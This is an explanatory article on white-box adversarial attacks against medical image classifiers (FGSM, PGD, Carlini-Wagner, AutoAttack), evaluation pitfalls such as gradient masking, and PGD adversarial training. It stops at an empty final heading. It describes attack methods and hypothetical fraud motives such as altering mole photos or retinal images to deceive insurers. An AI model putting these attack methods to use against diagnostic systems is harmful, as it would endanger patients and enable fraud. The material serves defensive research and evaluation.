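# Adversarial Training of Medical Image Classifiers against White-Box Attacks

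## Medical image classifiers and the white-box attacker

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a scan or photograph, such as a mammogram, a chest X-ray or a picture of the retina, and returns a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list. Most are deep neural networks. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of the first classifier that makes a diagnosis without a clinician's input. Someone who knows a network's inner workings can reverse its diagnosis by altering an image too slightly for the eye to notice. Adversarial training defends against this by training the network on altered images labelled with the correct diagnoses. This usually makes the network somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, and much of the later research tries to reduce that loss.

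### From pixels to a diagnosis

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, here scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white. (Colour images have three values per pixel.) In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, the first layer slides small grids of numbers called filters across the image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the brightness values underneath and adds up the products. Each filter therefore produces a map of where some simple pattern occurs. Later layers do the same to the maps from the layer before, with a nonlinear step in between that typically replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer combines the results into one score per diagnosis. The numbers in the filters and in the last layer are the network's weights, often millions of them. The arrangement of the layers is the network's architecture.

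A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If diagnosis k has score z_k, its probability is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all the diagnoses j. For example, if "diseased" scores 2.0 and "healthy" scores 0.5, their probabilities are 82% and 18%. With two diagnoses, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, which is 1.5 here.

The loss measures how wrong the network is on a given image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true diagnosis. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the patient is ill and 1.70 if the patient is healthy. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

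An attacker can use the same calculus to raise the loss. The attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the slope of the loss for each *pixel*, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases the loss. If the diagnosis changes, the result is an adversarial example. This is usually defined as an image x + δ that the network gets wrong, where x is the original image and δ changes each pixel by at most ε.

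That limit is called the perturbation budget. Studies often write it as a fraction of the full brightness range. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so one step between neighbouring levels is 1/255 of the range, and a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker make any pixel up to four levels lighter or darker.

Clean accuracy is a model's performance on unaltered test images. Adversarial accuracy is its performance on test images altered by an attack, and it means little unless the attack and its budget are stated. Some studies report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so random guessing gives 50%. It is useful where disease is rare. If 5% of patients are ill, a model that labels every patient healthy is 95% accurate, but its AUC is 50%.

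### Why tiny changes add up

A linear model, the simplest possible classifier, shows how a change of one brightness level can matter. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, which is positive for "diseased" and negative for "healthy". In this example, the input is a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01.

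An attacker can brighten each pixel that has a positive weight by 1/255 and darken each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the score by 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.00004, so all 50,176 changes together raise it by about 1.97. An image that started at −1, where the model assigns a 73% probability to healthy, ends at +0.97, where it assigns a 73% probability to diseased.

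Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. If a coin toss decides the direction of each pixel's change, the score typically moves by about 0.009, some 220 times less than under the attack. A model can therefore classify a grainy scan correctly and still fail on an altered image that looks cleaner. Image size also matters, because the attack's total effect grows with the number of pixels, while the visibility of the change depends mainly on how much each pixel changes.

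Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that neural networks, though not linear, behave nearly linearly over small distances, and that this accounts for much of their vulnerability to adversarial attacks. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes both this explanation and a later, compatible one, which is that networks rely on patterns that do predict the diagnosis but that a small change to the image can reverse.

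### What the attacker knows

In the linear example, the attacker had to know the sign of every weight. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weights of a real network, and can therefore compute the gradient for any image. Some definitions, such as the one in *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), also give the attacker the training set, but computing a gradient does not require it.

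A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. By submitting many slightly different images and watching how the probabilities change, the attacker can estimate the gradient or search for a successful perturbation without it. A transfer attacker doesn't need to query the target. This attacker trains or downloads a substitute network and runs a white-box attack on it. The altered images often fool the target too, since networks trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. Dong and colleagues call this case "no-box", while many other papers include it under "black-box". A grey-box attacker has full access for long enough to train a second network that produces perturbations, and needs no access afterwards.

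### How undefended models fail

Dong and colleagues measured how much white-box attacks reduce accuracy on Messidor, a public collection of 1,200 retinal photographs for detecting diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). They trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, on 960 of the photographs. Their main white-box attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps that raise the loss while staying within the budget. The table gives the undefended model's accuracy, in per cent, on the two-class version of the task.

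| Budget | White-box PGD | Black-box (Square Attack) | PGD transferred from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.3 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| 1/255 | 21.3 | 13.3 | 47.5 |
| 2/255 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 36.7 |
| 4/255 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| 8/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.4 |

At a perturbation size of 2/255, the model classifies about 21 of 240 photographs correctly. This is far worse than tossing a coin, because the attacker knows the correct answer and alters each photograph to make the model give a different one.

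As the middle column shows, Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs, surprisingly did more damage than PGD with full access to the weights. It took far longer, about 548 seconds against 23, and on photographs of skin lesions PGD did more damage, leaving 22.8% accuracy at 2/255 against 30.3% for Square Attack. Still, keeping the weights secret would have done little to protect this retinal model from an attacker who could query it freely. The result also shows that the 8.8% accuracy under PGD overestimated the model's worst-case accuracy, since PGD had missed some harmful changes.

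Classifiers with clean accuracies well above 71.3%, which is poor for a two-way choice, can also break easily. In the earlier *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three classifiers modelled on leading published systems, with clean accuracies of 91.0% for diabetic retinopathy, 94.9% for collapsed lung and 87.6% for melanoma. White-box PGD with a budget of 0.02, about 5/255, cut all three to 0%, and the models gave their wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%. Altered images transferred from a separately trained network cut the accuracies to 0.01%, 15.1% and 37.9%, in the same order.

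That transfer test favored the attacker, since the substitute had the same architecture as the target. Dong and colleagues used a substitute with a different architecture, and on a three-way classification of skin lesions their transferred PGD images at 2/255 lowered accuracy only from 60.0% to 55.6%. White-box PGD at the same budget lowered it to 2.6%. Knowing the weights can therefore help an attacker a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the task and on what else the attacker has.

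Classifiers for other kinds of scan are no more robust. Dong and colleagues found that an attack at 1/255 reduced the AUC of a 14-disease chest X-ray model from 71.0% to 23.3%. An AUC that far below 50% means the model usually ranks a patient without the disease above one who has it. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites accuracies of 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI at a budget of 0.004, which is also about one brightness level.

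An exception appears in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (2022), in which Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues compared networks of different sizes that were about equally accurate on clean chest X-rays. Under the same PGD attack, the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet fell from 96.9% to 0.83%, while that of a small five-layer network fell only from 96.4% to 88.4%. They reported these figures for the attack budget at which the gap between networks was widest, so the gap is smaller at other budgets. But the small network was also more robust on skin images and retinal cross-sections, and they recommend that hospitals without the means to defend a model choose the smallest one that performs adequately.

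### Who would attack, and how

The obvious motive for an attack is money. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe a hypothetical insurance case. An insurer requires a melanoma classifier to confirm each mole before it pays for removal, so dishonest clinics submit photographs of other patients' moles. When the insurer starts checking that the images belong to the right patient, the clinics make imperceptible changes to the real photographs instead. Such fraud is plausible, since the 2018 paper mentions a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. Insurers have the opposite incentive, and could alter mildly positive retinal images so that the classifier labels them healthy and they avoid paying for surgery.

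Drug trials are another possible target. If a regulator accepts an algorithm's reading of scans as evidence that a drug works, a company could alter the scans taken after treatment. Some attackers might mean well. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who games a risk model because it would otherwise deny a painkiller to a patient who badly needs it. Borderline cases would suit all of these attackers best, since specialists already disagree about them and a human reviewer would have little reason to object.

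An attacker who can alter a scan could swap it for another patient's instead of using gradients to perturb it. According to the 2018 paper, software can catch a swap by comparing the new image with the patient's earlier ones, because retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are often nearly as individual as fingerprints. A perturbation of a few brightness levels leaves those personal features in place.

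The attacker needs the image and some knowledge of the model. A clinic that submits its own photographs already has the image, but an outsider would have to break in. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) lists three ways to do this: altering the data before the model receives it, compromising the image-processing infrastructure, or changing files in transit between systems. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) describes radiology departments as particularly vulnerable to cyberattacks in general, which makes such a break-in more plausible.

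The weights are harder to obtain when a vendor keeps them on its own servers. An employee could leak them, or an intruder could copy them from a machine that runs the model on site. Some weights are already public. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) describes attacks on public tokenizers, components that convert a medical image into a sequence of codes for a larger model. A hospital that builds on a public component gives attackers white-box access to that part of its system. When only the architecture is public, an attacker has to use a substitute model, and *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) notes that open-source architectures make such attacks easier. They are also easier against medical classifiers than against most others, because so many medical classifiers start from the same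 few pretrained networks.

None of this is evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that such attacks had "yet to be found" in health care, and the 2026 paper on chest X-rays still discusses malicious use as a theoretical possibility. *Incident Report* (2026), published on the website AI Security Wire, describes an attack on several hundred chest X-rays at an NHS trust in the east of England. The article is unsigned and names neither the trust nor the vendor, so its claim is unverified.

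### Testing for the worst case

If attackers with the weights are so rare, why should anyone test against them? The best reason is a matter of logic. Any altered image that a black-box or transfer attacker could submit within the budget is also one that a white-box attacker could submit. A model that withstood *every* change within the budget would therefore withstand all of these attackers, whatever they knew. A test with a weaker attacker gives no such assurance, and it goes out of date as soon as the weights leak. (In practice even a white-box attack finds only some of the harmful changes, as the Messidor figures show, and changes outside the budget, such as rotating the image, are a separate problem.)

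A more modest position is that a model need not survive the strongest known attack, but nobody should deploy one untested. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) attributes this view to a 2019 roadmap for machine learning in health care by Wiens and colleagues.

Defending a model takes much more work than testing it, so the rarity of attackers matters more in deciding whether to defend. Finlayson and colleagues took seriously the case for waiting, because early rules could commit hospitals to a mistaken view of the threat and delay tools that help patients. But hospital software changes slowly, so a vulnerable model installed today may stay in use for years. In 2013, most American hospitals still recorded diagnoses with a coding scheme from 1978. As a less demanding safeguard for the meantime, Finlayson and colleagues suggested storing a digital fingerprint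 of each image at capture and comparing it with the file that reaches the model. This check would expose any later alteration, however small, if the hospital's systems could support it.

Adversarial training works even without such a check, but it lowers accuracy on clean images, which affects every patient. Suppose it lowers clean accuracy by 5 points and raises accuracy under attack by 50. With all errors weighted equally, it prevents more errors than it causes only if more than one image in eleven comes from an attacker. No one has suggested a rate close to that. The case for adversarial training therefore depends on deliberate errors doing more harm than accidental ones, or on greatly reducing the loss of clean accuracy.

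## Projected gradient descent attacks and how to test a defence against them

Adversarial accuracy is less informative when the attack is weak, because a weak attack makes any model look robust. Most studies of medical classifiers use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a simpler one-step attack many times and corrects its direction at each step.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

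Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the altered image x′ as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is the correct diagnosis, L is the loss and ε is the perturbation budget. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓL, has one slope per pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, so every pixel gets brighter or darker by the whole budget.

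FGSM needs only the sign of each slope, not its size. Over small distances, the loss changes by about the sum of g_i × δ_i, where g_i is the slope for pixel i and δ_i is the change to that pixel. Each δ_i can lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, regardless of the changes to other pixels, so each term is largest when the pixel moves the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, even if the slope is tiny. For logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, FGSM finds the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

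Deep networks are only roughly linear, so the slope at the original image can mislead an attacker who takes a large step. On the four-class version of the Messidor retinal task, Dong and colleagues found that FGSM left 9.2% accuracy at 4/255 but 20.4% at 8/255, where PGD left 0.0%. The larger budget allows every change the smaller one does, so the true worst-case accuracy cannot have risen. FGSM's single step had overshot harmful changes closer to the original image.

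### Many steps: projected gradient descent

PGD takes small steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard white-box attack. Its update is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ]

where x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the altered image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection that returns the image to the budget. A full run goes as follows.

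1. Add a random number between −ε and +ε to each pixel of the original image. (Some studies skip this and start from the original.)
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Keep only the sign of the gradient for each pixel.
4. Move each pixel by α in that direction.
5. Project: if a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the edge of the budget.
6. Clip: if a pixel is now darker than black or lighter than white, set it to black or white. For an 8-bit image the valid range is 0 to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.
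7. Repeat from the second instruction until the chosen number of steps is complete.

Suppose the budget is 4/255, the step size is 1/255, and one pixel has grey level 100 in the original image. The run starts from the original, and brightening this pixel keeps raising the loss. The first four steps take the pixel to 101, 102, 103 and 104. The fifth would take it to 105, but the projection returns it to 104, where it stays while its slope is positive. If changes in the other pixels later make the slope negative, the pixel drops to 103. Clipping stops a pixel that starts at 253 from going above 255.

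A quick check on any published attack is to multiply its step size α by its number of steps T, which gives the furthest it can move a pixel. If T × α is less than the budget ε, the attack cannot use its whole budget. For example, a study that states a budget of 8/255 but takes five steps of 1/255 from the original image has tested a budget of only 5/255. With a random start, a pixel may begin at one edge of the budget when the most harmful value is at the other, so T × α should be at least 2ε to put every value within reach.

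Dong and colleagues took 20 steps of 1/255, and the total of 20/255 passes both versions of the check at their largest budget, 8/255. At their smallest budget, 1/255, each step is as large as the budget itself, so pixels whose gradients change sign jump back and forth instead of settling. This may partly explain why Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did more damage than PGD to their undefended retinal model at that budget.

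An attack can pass the check and still be weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so a run of 1,000 steps may be little better than a much shorter one. Running PGD from several random starting points sometimes helps more than adding steps. The tester then counts the model as correct on an image only if the model classifies it correctly in every run.

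Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point affects PGD's result. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a few images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The runs ended at altered images that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find changes with a much higher loss than PGD does. If so, a model that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out rare, isolated changes with a much higher loss.

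### Grey levels and saved files

Multiplying a budget by the number of steps between black and white converts it to grey levels. There are 255 steps in an 8-bit image and 4,095 in a 12-bit one, a common format for X-ray and CT scans.

| Budget | Levels in an 8-bit image | Levels in a 12-bit image |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 16 |
| 2/255 | 2 | 32 |
| 4/255 | 4 | 64 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 82 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 128 |

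PGD treats brightness as continuous, but an image file stores only whole levels. If the attack raises an 8-bit pixel from 100 to 100.4, saving the image rounds it back to 100, while a rise to 100.6 becomes 101. An attack with a budget below half a level would therefore not change the saved file. In a 12-bit file, the same rise of 0.4/255 of the full range is about six levels and survives saving, though it may still be lost if software converts the scan to 8 bits before the model receives it.

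In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner rounded every altered image to whole pixel levels before counting the attack as a success, a step most researchers ignored at the time. Rounding weakened their attacks slightly, but they could always repair the damage by adjusting pixels one at a time. They could still make a network give everyday photographs any label they chose by changing each pixel by a single level. Rounding alone is therefore a poor defence, but a study that never saves its altered images as files is testing a stronger attacker, one who can feed unrounded numbers straight into the network instead of having to submit a file.

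### The Carlini-Wagner loss

PGD can fail when it uses cross-entropy as its loss. With two diagnoses, the gradient of cross-entropy equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the score gap, where p is the probability that the model gives to the true diagnosis and the gap is the wrong diagnosis's score minus the true one's. If the model is extremely confident, say p = 0.99999999, then 1 − p rounds to zero at the usual 32-bit precision. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, and PGD leaves the image unchanged even if a small change would make the model choose the wrong diagnosis.

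Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses for attacks and found that cross-entropy, the most popular at the time, did worst. The loss now named after them skips the probabilities and uses the scores:

CW(x, y) = (highest score of any wrong diagnosis) − (score of the true diagnosis)

If a patient is ill and the model scores "diseased" at 2.0 and "healthy" at 0.5, the loss is 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5. The loss is positive exactly when the model's answer is wrong, and its gradient does not shrink as the model becomes more confident.

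Their original attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, by minimising the size of the change plus a constant c times a version of this loss. A search finds the smallest c that works. Another setting, κ, is the margin by which the wrong label's score must exceed all others. In studies that list "CW" at a fixed budget, the attack is usually PGD with this loss in place of cross-entropy.

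On the two-class skin lesion task at 8/255, PGD with cross-entropy loss left Dong and colleagues' undefended model with 12.8% accuracy, while the CW attack left it with 2.1%. With only two diagnoses, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + exp(CW)), so the two losses rise together, their gradients have the same signs, and PGD would take identical steps with either in exact arithmetic. The gap therefore probably comes from gradients that the computer rounded to zero, or from some other difference in how the attacks were run. Either way, the PGD figure overstates the model's robustness. PGD also left slightly more accuracy at 8/255 than at 4/255 (12.5%), which should not happen with a larger perturbation limit.

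### AutoAttack

Testers can easily choose a poor step size, loss or number of restarts, and those testing their own defence have little incentive to look for better settings. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into a standard test called AutoAttack.

The first attack is APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs, with cross-entropy as the loss. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found.

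The second attack is APGD with a loss that Croce and Hein designed, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form it is

DLR(x, y) = −(z_true − z_best wrong) / (z_1st − z_3rd)

where z_1st and z_3rd are the highest and third-highest scores. If the true diagnosis scores 5 and the others score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 makes the model look far more confident without changing any diagnosis, and the DLR loss stays at −0.5. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one particular wrong class at a time.

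The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and succeeds if that perturbation is within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses up to 5,000 queries per image. The model counts as correct on an image only if its prediction stays correct under all four attacks.

The DLR loss needs at least three class scores, and the variant in AutoAttack needs four. The standard version of AutoAttack therefore does not work on a model that only separates "diseased" from "healthy", as many medical classifiers do. A study that reports AutoAttack results for such a model, as Dong and colleagues do, must have dropped or replaced the DLR loss, so its results may not be comparable with those from the standard version.

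Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest 49 models from published papers on defences, all trained on digits or everyday photographs. Adversarial accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One digit classifier's accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Six further models with randomised defences lost between 5.9 and 37.7 points.

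The model from Mądry and colleagues fared much better. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, so their conjecture about PGD was nearly right for their own model, though badly wrong for many others. One of the retested models shows why a mixture of attacks is useful. Its original paper reported 52.4% accuracy. FAB found no harmful changes, but APGD with the DLR loss lowered accuracy to 32.3%, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.4%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%.

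PGD can be just as misleading on medical images. HAT, a variant of adversarial training that Dong and colleagues compared with other defences, kept 11.3% accuracy on the four-class retinal task under PGD at 8/255, but only 1.7% under AutoAttack. For ordinary PGD adversarial training, the two figures were close, at 30.0% and 28.3%. AutoAttack took 739 seconds on the retinal photographs, against 23 for PGD. The extra time matters little in a final test but a lot in training, where the attack has to run for every batch of images.

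### Gradient masking and adapted attacks

Many of the defences that failed had only made the gradient useless for finding harmful changes to an image, without removing those changes. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause it.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes an operation with no useful slope. For example, JPEG compression, which some researchers have proposed as a defence for medical images, rounds numbers, and the slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. Stochastic gradients come from randomised defences, such as those that alter each image at random before classification, so the attacker gets a different gradient every time. Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large for the attack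 to use, typically because the image passes through many stages of computation.

An attacker who knows the defence can work around compression, randomness and tiny gradients. For compression, the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, then submits the altered image to the real system. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random runs, a technique called expectation over transformation. The attacker can often make tiny gradients usable by computing them from the scores instead of the probabilities, or by dividing all the scores by a constant. Croce and Hein found that PGD with cross-entropy was ineffective on a CIFAR-10 model because almost every entry in the gradient was zero, and that dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

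Defensive distillation failed in a similar way. It trains a network with its scores divided by a constant, then removes the division when the network is used. The scores are then so far apart that the probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1. Its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of attacks to 0.5%, but *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) recounts that the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded every time.

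Some simple checks can reveal masking before anyone designs an adapted attack. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists several:

- A white-box attack should do more damage than one without gradients, since it has more information.
- More steps should do more damage, at least until the attack levels off.
- A larger budget should do more damage.
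- With no budget at all, the attack should succeed on every image, because the attacker could replace the scan with a completely different picture.

A failed check means that the attack missed something. A defence is not always the cause, since the undefended retinal model also failed the first check.

Another check is to plot the loss in a small region around an image. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) does this for a defence that processes each image randomly before classifying it. The loss surface was covered in spikes, where a gradient attack would quickly get stuck. Switching off the randomness made the surface much smoother, although one significant obstacle remained. The plot was one of two existing tests that would have shown that the original evaluation was unreliable.

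*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these checks on a new type of randomised network that has no adversarial training. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.8% on clean images and 76.6% under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models at 8/255. Accuracy under PGD fell steadily from 79.8% with 10 steps to 76.1% with 100, and accuracy under Square Attack was 81.8%, so the network passed two of the checks. But accuracy was only 70.6% on images made by attacking an ordinary network and then transferred to this one. A white-box attacker could have submitted those same images, so AutoAttack had missed many harmful changes, and the network's worst-case accuracy is at most about 70.6%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adapted attacks may lower it further.

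Passing every check does not prove that a defence is robust. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree, and notes that designing a strong enough attack for a model suspected of it is slow and that the right design is often not obvious. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. A convincing evaluation also includes at least one serious attempt to break that particular defence.

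### Following an attack step by step

PGD also produces a record of how the loss and the diagnosis change during the attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) asked whether such records show how robust a model is. The study used three copies of a small network and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of clothing. One copy had ordinary training and two had adversarial training, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 (about 26 and 51 grey levels), which are far larger than the usual medical ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent under 20 steps of PGD with three restarts.

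| Training | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.0 | 73.0 | 8.4 |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.4 | 75.3 | 68.2 |

The average loss followed almost the same curve for both adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.39 and 0.44. Durgule contrasts this with their accuracies at a budget of 0.2, which differ by 60 points, and concludes that loss curves are a poor measure of robustness. This comparison is unfair because the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1. At that budget the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar curves are to be expected.

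Durgule also compared the gradient's direction from one step to the next, on a scale where 1 means no change. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 was at least as robust at both budgets, so smooth, stable gradients are not in themselves a sign of robustness. Durgule found it more informative to record the step at which each image was first misclassified, which was usually the first step for the network with ordinary training.

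In practice, the accuracies matter more than the curves. The network trained at 0.1 appears about as accurate as the other one until the attack budget exceeds 0.1. Its accuracy then collapses, a drop that testing at a single budget would not have shown.

### Two traps of measurement

A model that labels every patient healthy never changes its answer, so no attack can lower its accuracy. Where disease is rare, its clean and adversarial accuracy are both high. Khan and colleagues likewise note that the most stable function is a constant, which is useless for prediction.

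A model can appear robust to PGD because it gives nearly every image the same label. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, a two-class retinal model trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training, had 55.0% accuracy on clean photographs and 54.6% under PGD at 2/255. The attack barely lowered its accuracy, but its clean accuracy was already close to the 50% expected from random guessing. A near-constant model could produce similar figures, so a study should report accuracy separately for ill and healthy patients, and compare overall accuracy with what a constant answer would score. Reporting the AUC also helps, since a constant model scores only 50%.

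An attack can push the AUC below 50%, the level of random guessing, because the attacker knows the true diagnoses and can lower the scores of ill patients while raising those of healthy ones. Suppose a model gives an ill patient a 70% probability of disease and a healthy patient 40%. If the attack shifts each figure by 20 points, they become 50% and 60%, and the model now ranks the healthy patient higher. If the attack reverses the ranking of every pair of ill and healthy patients, the AUC falls to zero. The AUC of the undefended chest X-ray model that Dong and colleagues tested fell to 11.7% with perturbations of up to 8/255. Reversing such a model's answers would not fix it, because it would then be wrong about most unaltered scans.

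A useless model can appear more robust than a defended one if only the adversarial AUC is considered. After PGD adversarial training, the chest X-ray model had an AUC of 71.4% on clean images, which fell to 35.5% under attack at 8/255. A model that gave every scan the same score would have kept an AUC of 50% under the same attack.

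## Training a classifier on projected-gradient-descent samples

Projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack used to test models, can also generate their training images. In PGD adversarial training, the network learns only from images that PGD has altered.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues expressed the goal of this training in one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

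Here θ is the network's weights, and E is the average over images x and their correct diagnoses y. The inner maximum is the attack, which keeps the weights fixed and uses the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for the weights that minimise the average of this worst-case loss. Ordinary training minimises the same average without the inner maximum.

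The objective doesn't depend on any particular attack. With two diagnoses, a loss below 0.69 means the network gives the true one a probability above 50%, so no change within the budget can reverse the diagnosis of an image whose worst-case loss is below 0.69. PGD only approximates the worst-case loss, so a loss below 0.69 on PGD samples suggests that the diagnosis will hold but doesn't guarantee it.

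### One training batch

Training alternates between attacking the network and correcting it.

1. Draw a batch of images, say 64, with their correct diagnoses.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image.
3. Feed the altered images to the network and compute the loss against the correct diagnoses.
4. Update the weights to lower the average loss, as in ordinary training.
5. Discard the altered images and draw the next batch.

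The altered images become outdated because each update changes the network, and with it which alterations are most harmful. Making all the images in advance would take much less computation, but the network would learn to withstand only those images. Mądry and colleagues note that white-box PGD still reliably causes errors in networks trained on images from attacks on other networks.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, with seven steps of 2/255 from a random start. Seven steps can change a pixel value by at most 14/255, slightly less than the 16/255 needed to cross the full allowed range, but each image gets a new random start every time it is used in training. The trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 50.0% under the seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step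 attack.

### Why the worst case is a usable training signal

The weight update treats the altered image as fixed, but the worst change to the image depends on the weights, so a different change may be the worst one after the update. It is therefore not obvious that lowering the loss on the old altered image also lowers the worst-case loss.

Under certain conditions it does, by a theorem that Danskin published in 1967. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) applies it to adversarial training. For one image, it gives

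∇_θ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

where δ* is the worst change for the current weights. A toy case shows why. Suppose there is one weight w and one pixel change δ, and the loss is wδ − δ². When w is 1, the worst change is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. If w rises to 1.1, the worst change moves to 0.55 and the loss to 0.3025. At the old change of 0.5, the loss would have risen to 0.30, which is nearly the whole increase. The worst change sits at the top of a hill, where a small sideways move barely alters the height.

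Training real networks breaks two of the theorem's conditions, because the loss has kinks, for example where a layer replaces negative numbers with zero, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on altered images fell steadily throughout training.

*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that training converges even with an approximate attack, provided the attack comes close enough to the maximum loss and the loss meets some further assumptions. Closeness is measured by using the slopes of the loss at the altered image to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget. A pixel with slope 3 that could still move 1/255 in the harmful direction adds 3/255 to this estimate. Convergence means that training settles down, though not necessarily at a low loss.

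The same calculus shows what the training does to a network. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, approximate the worst-case loss for a small budget. To first order, it is

L(x, y) + ε × (sum of the absolute slopes of all the pixels)

Adversarial training therefore lowers the ordinary loss and flattens its slopes with respect to the input pixels. With flatter slopes, the many tiny pixel changes that can fool an undefended model have less combined effect. But too much flattening removes detail that helps with diagnosis, which is one reason accuracy on clean images usually falls.

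### Weak attacks and small networks

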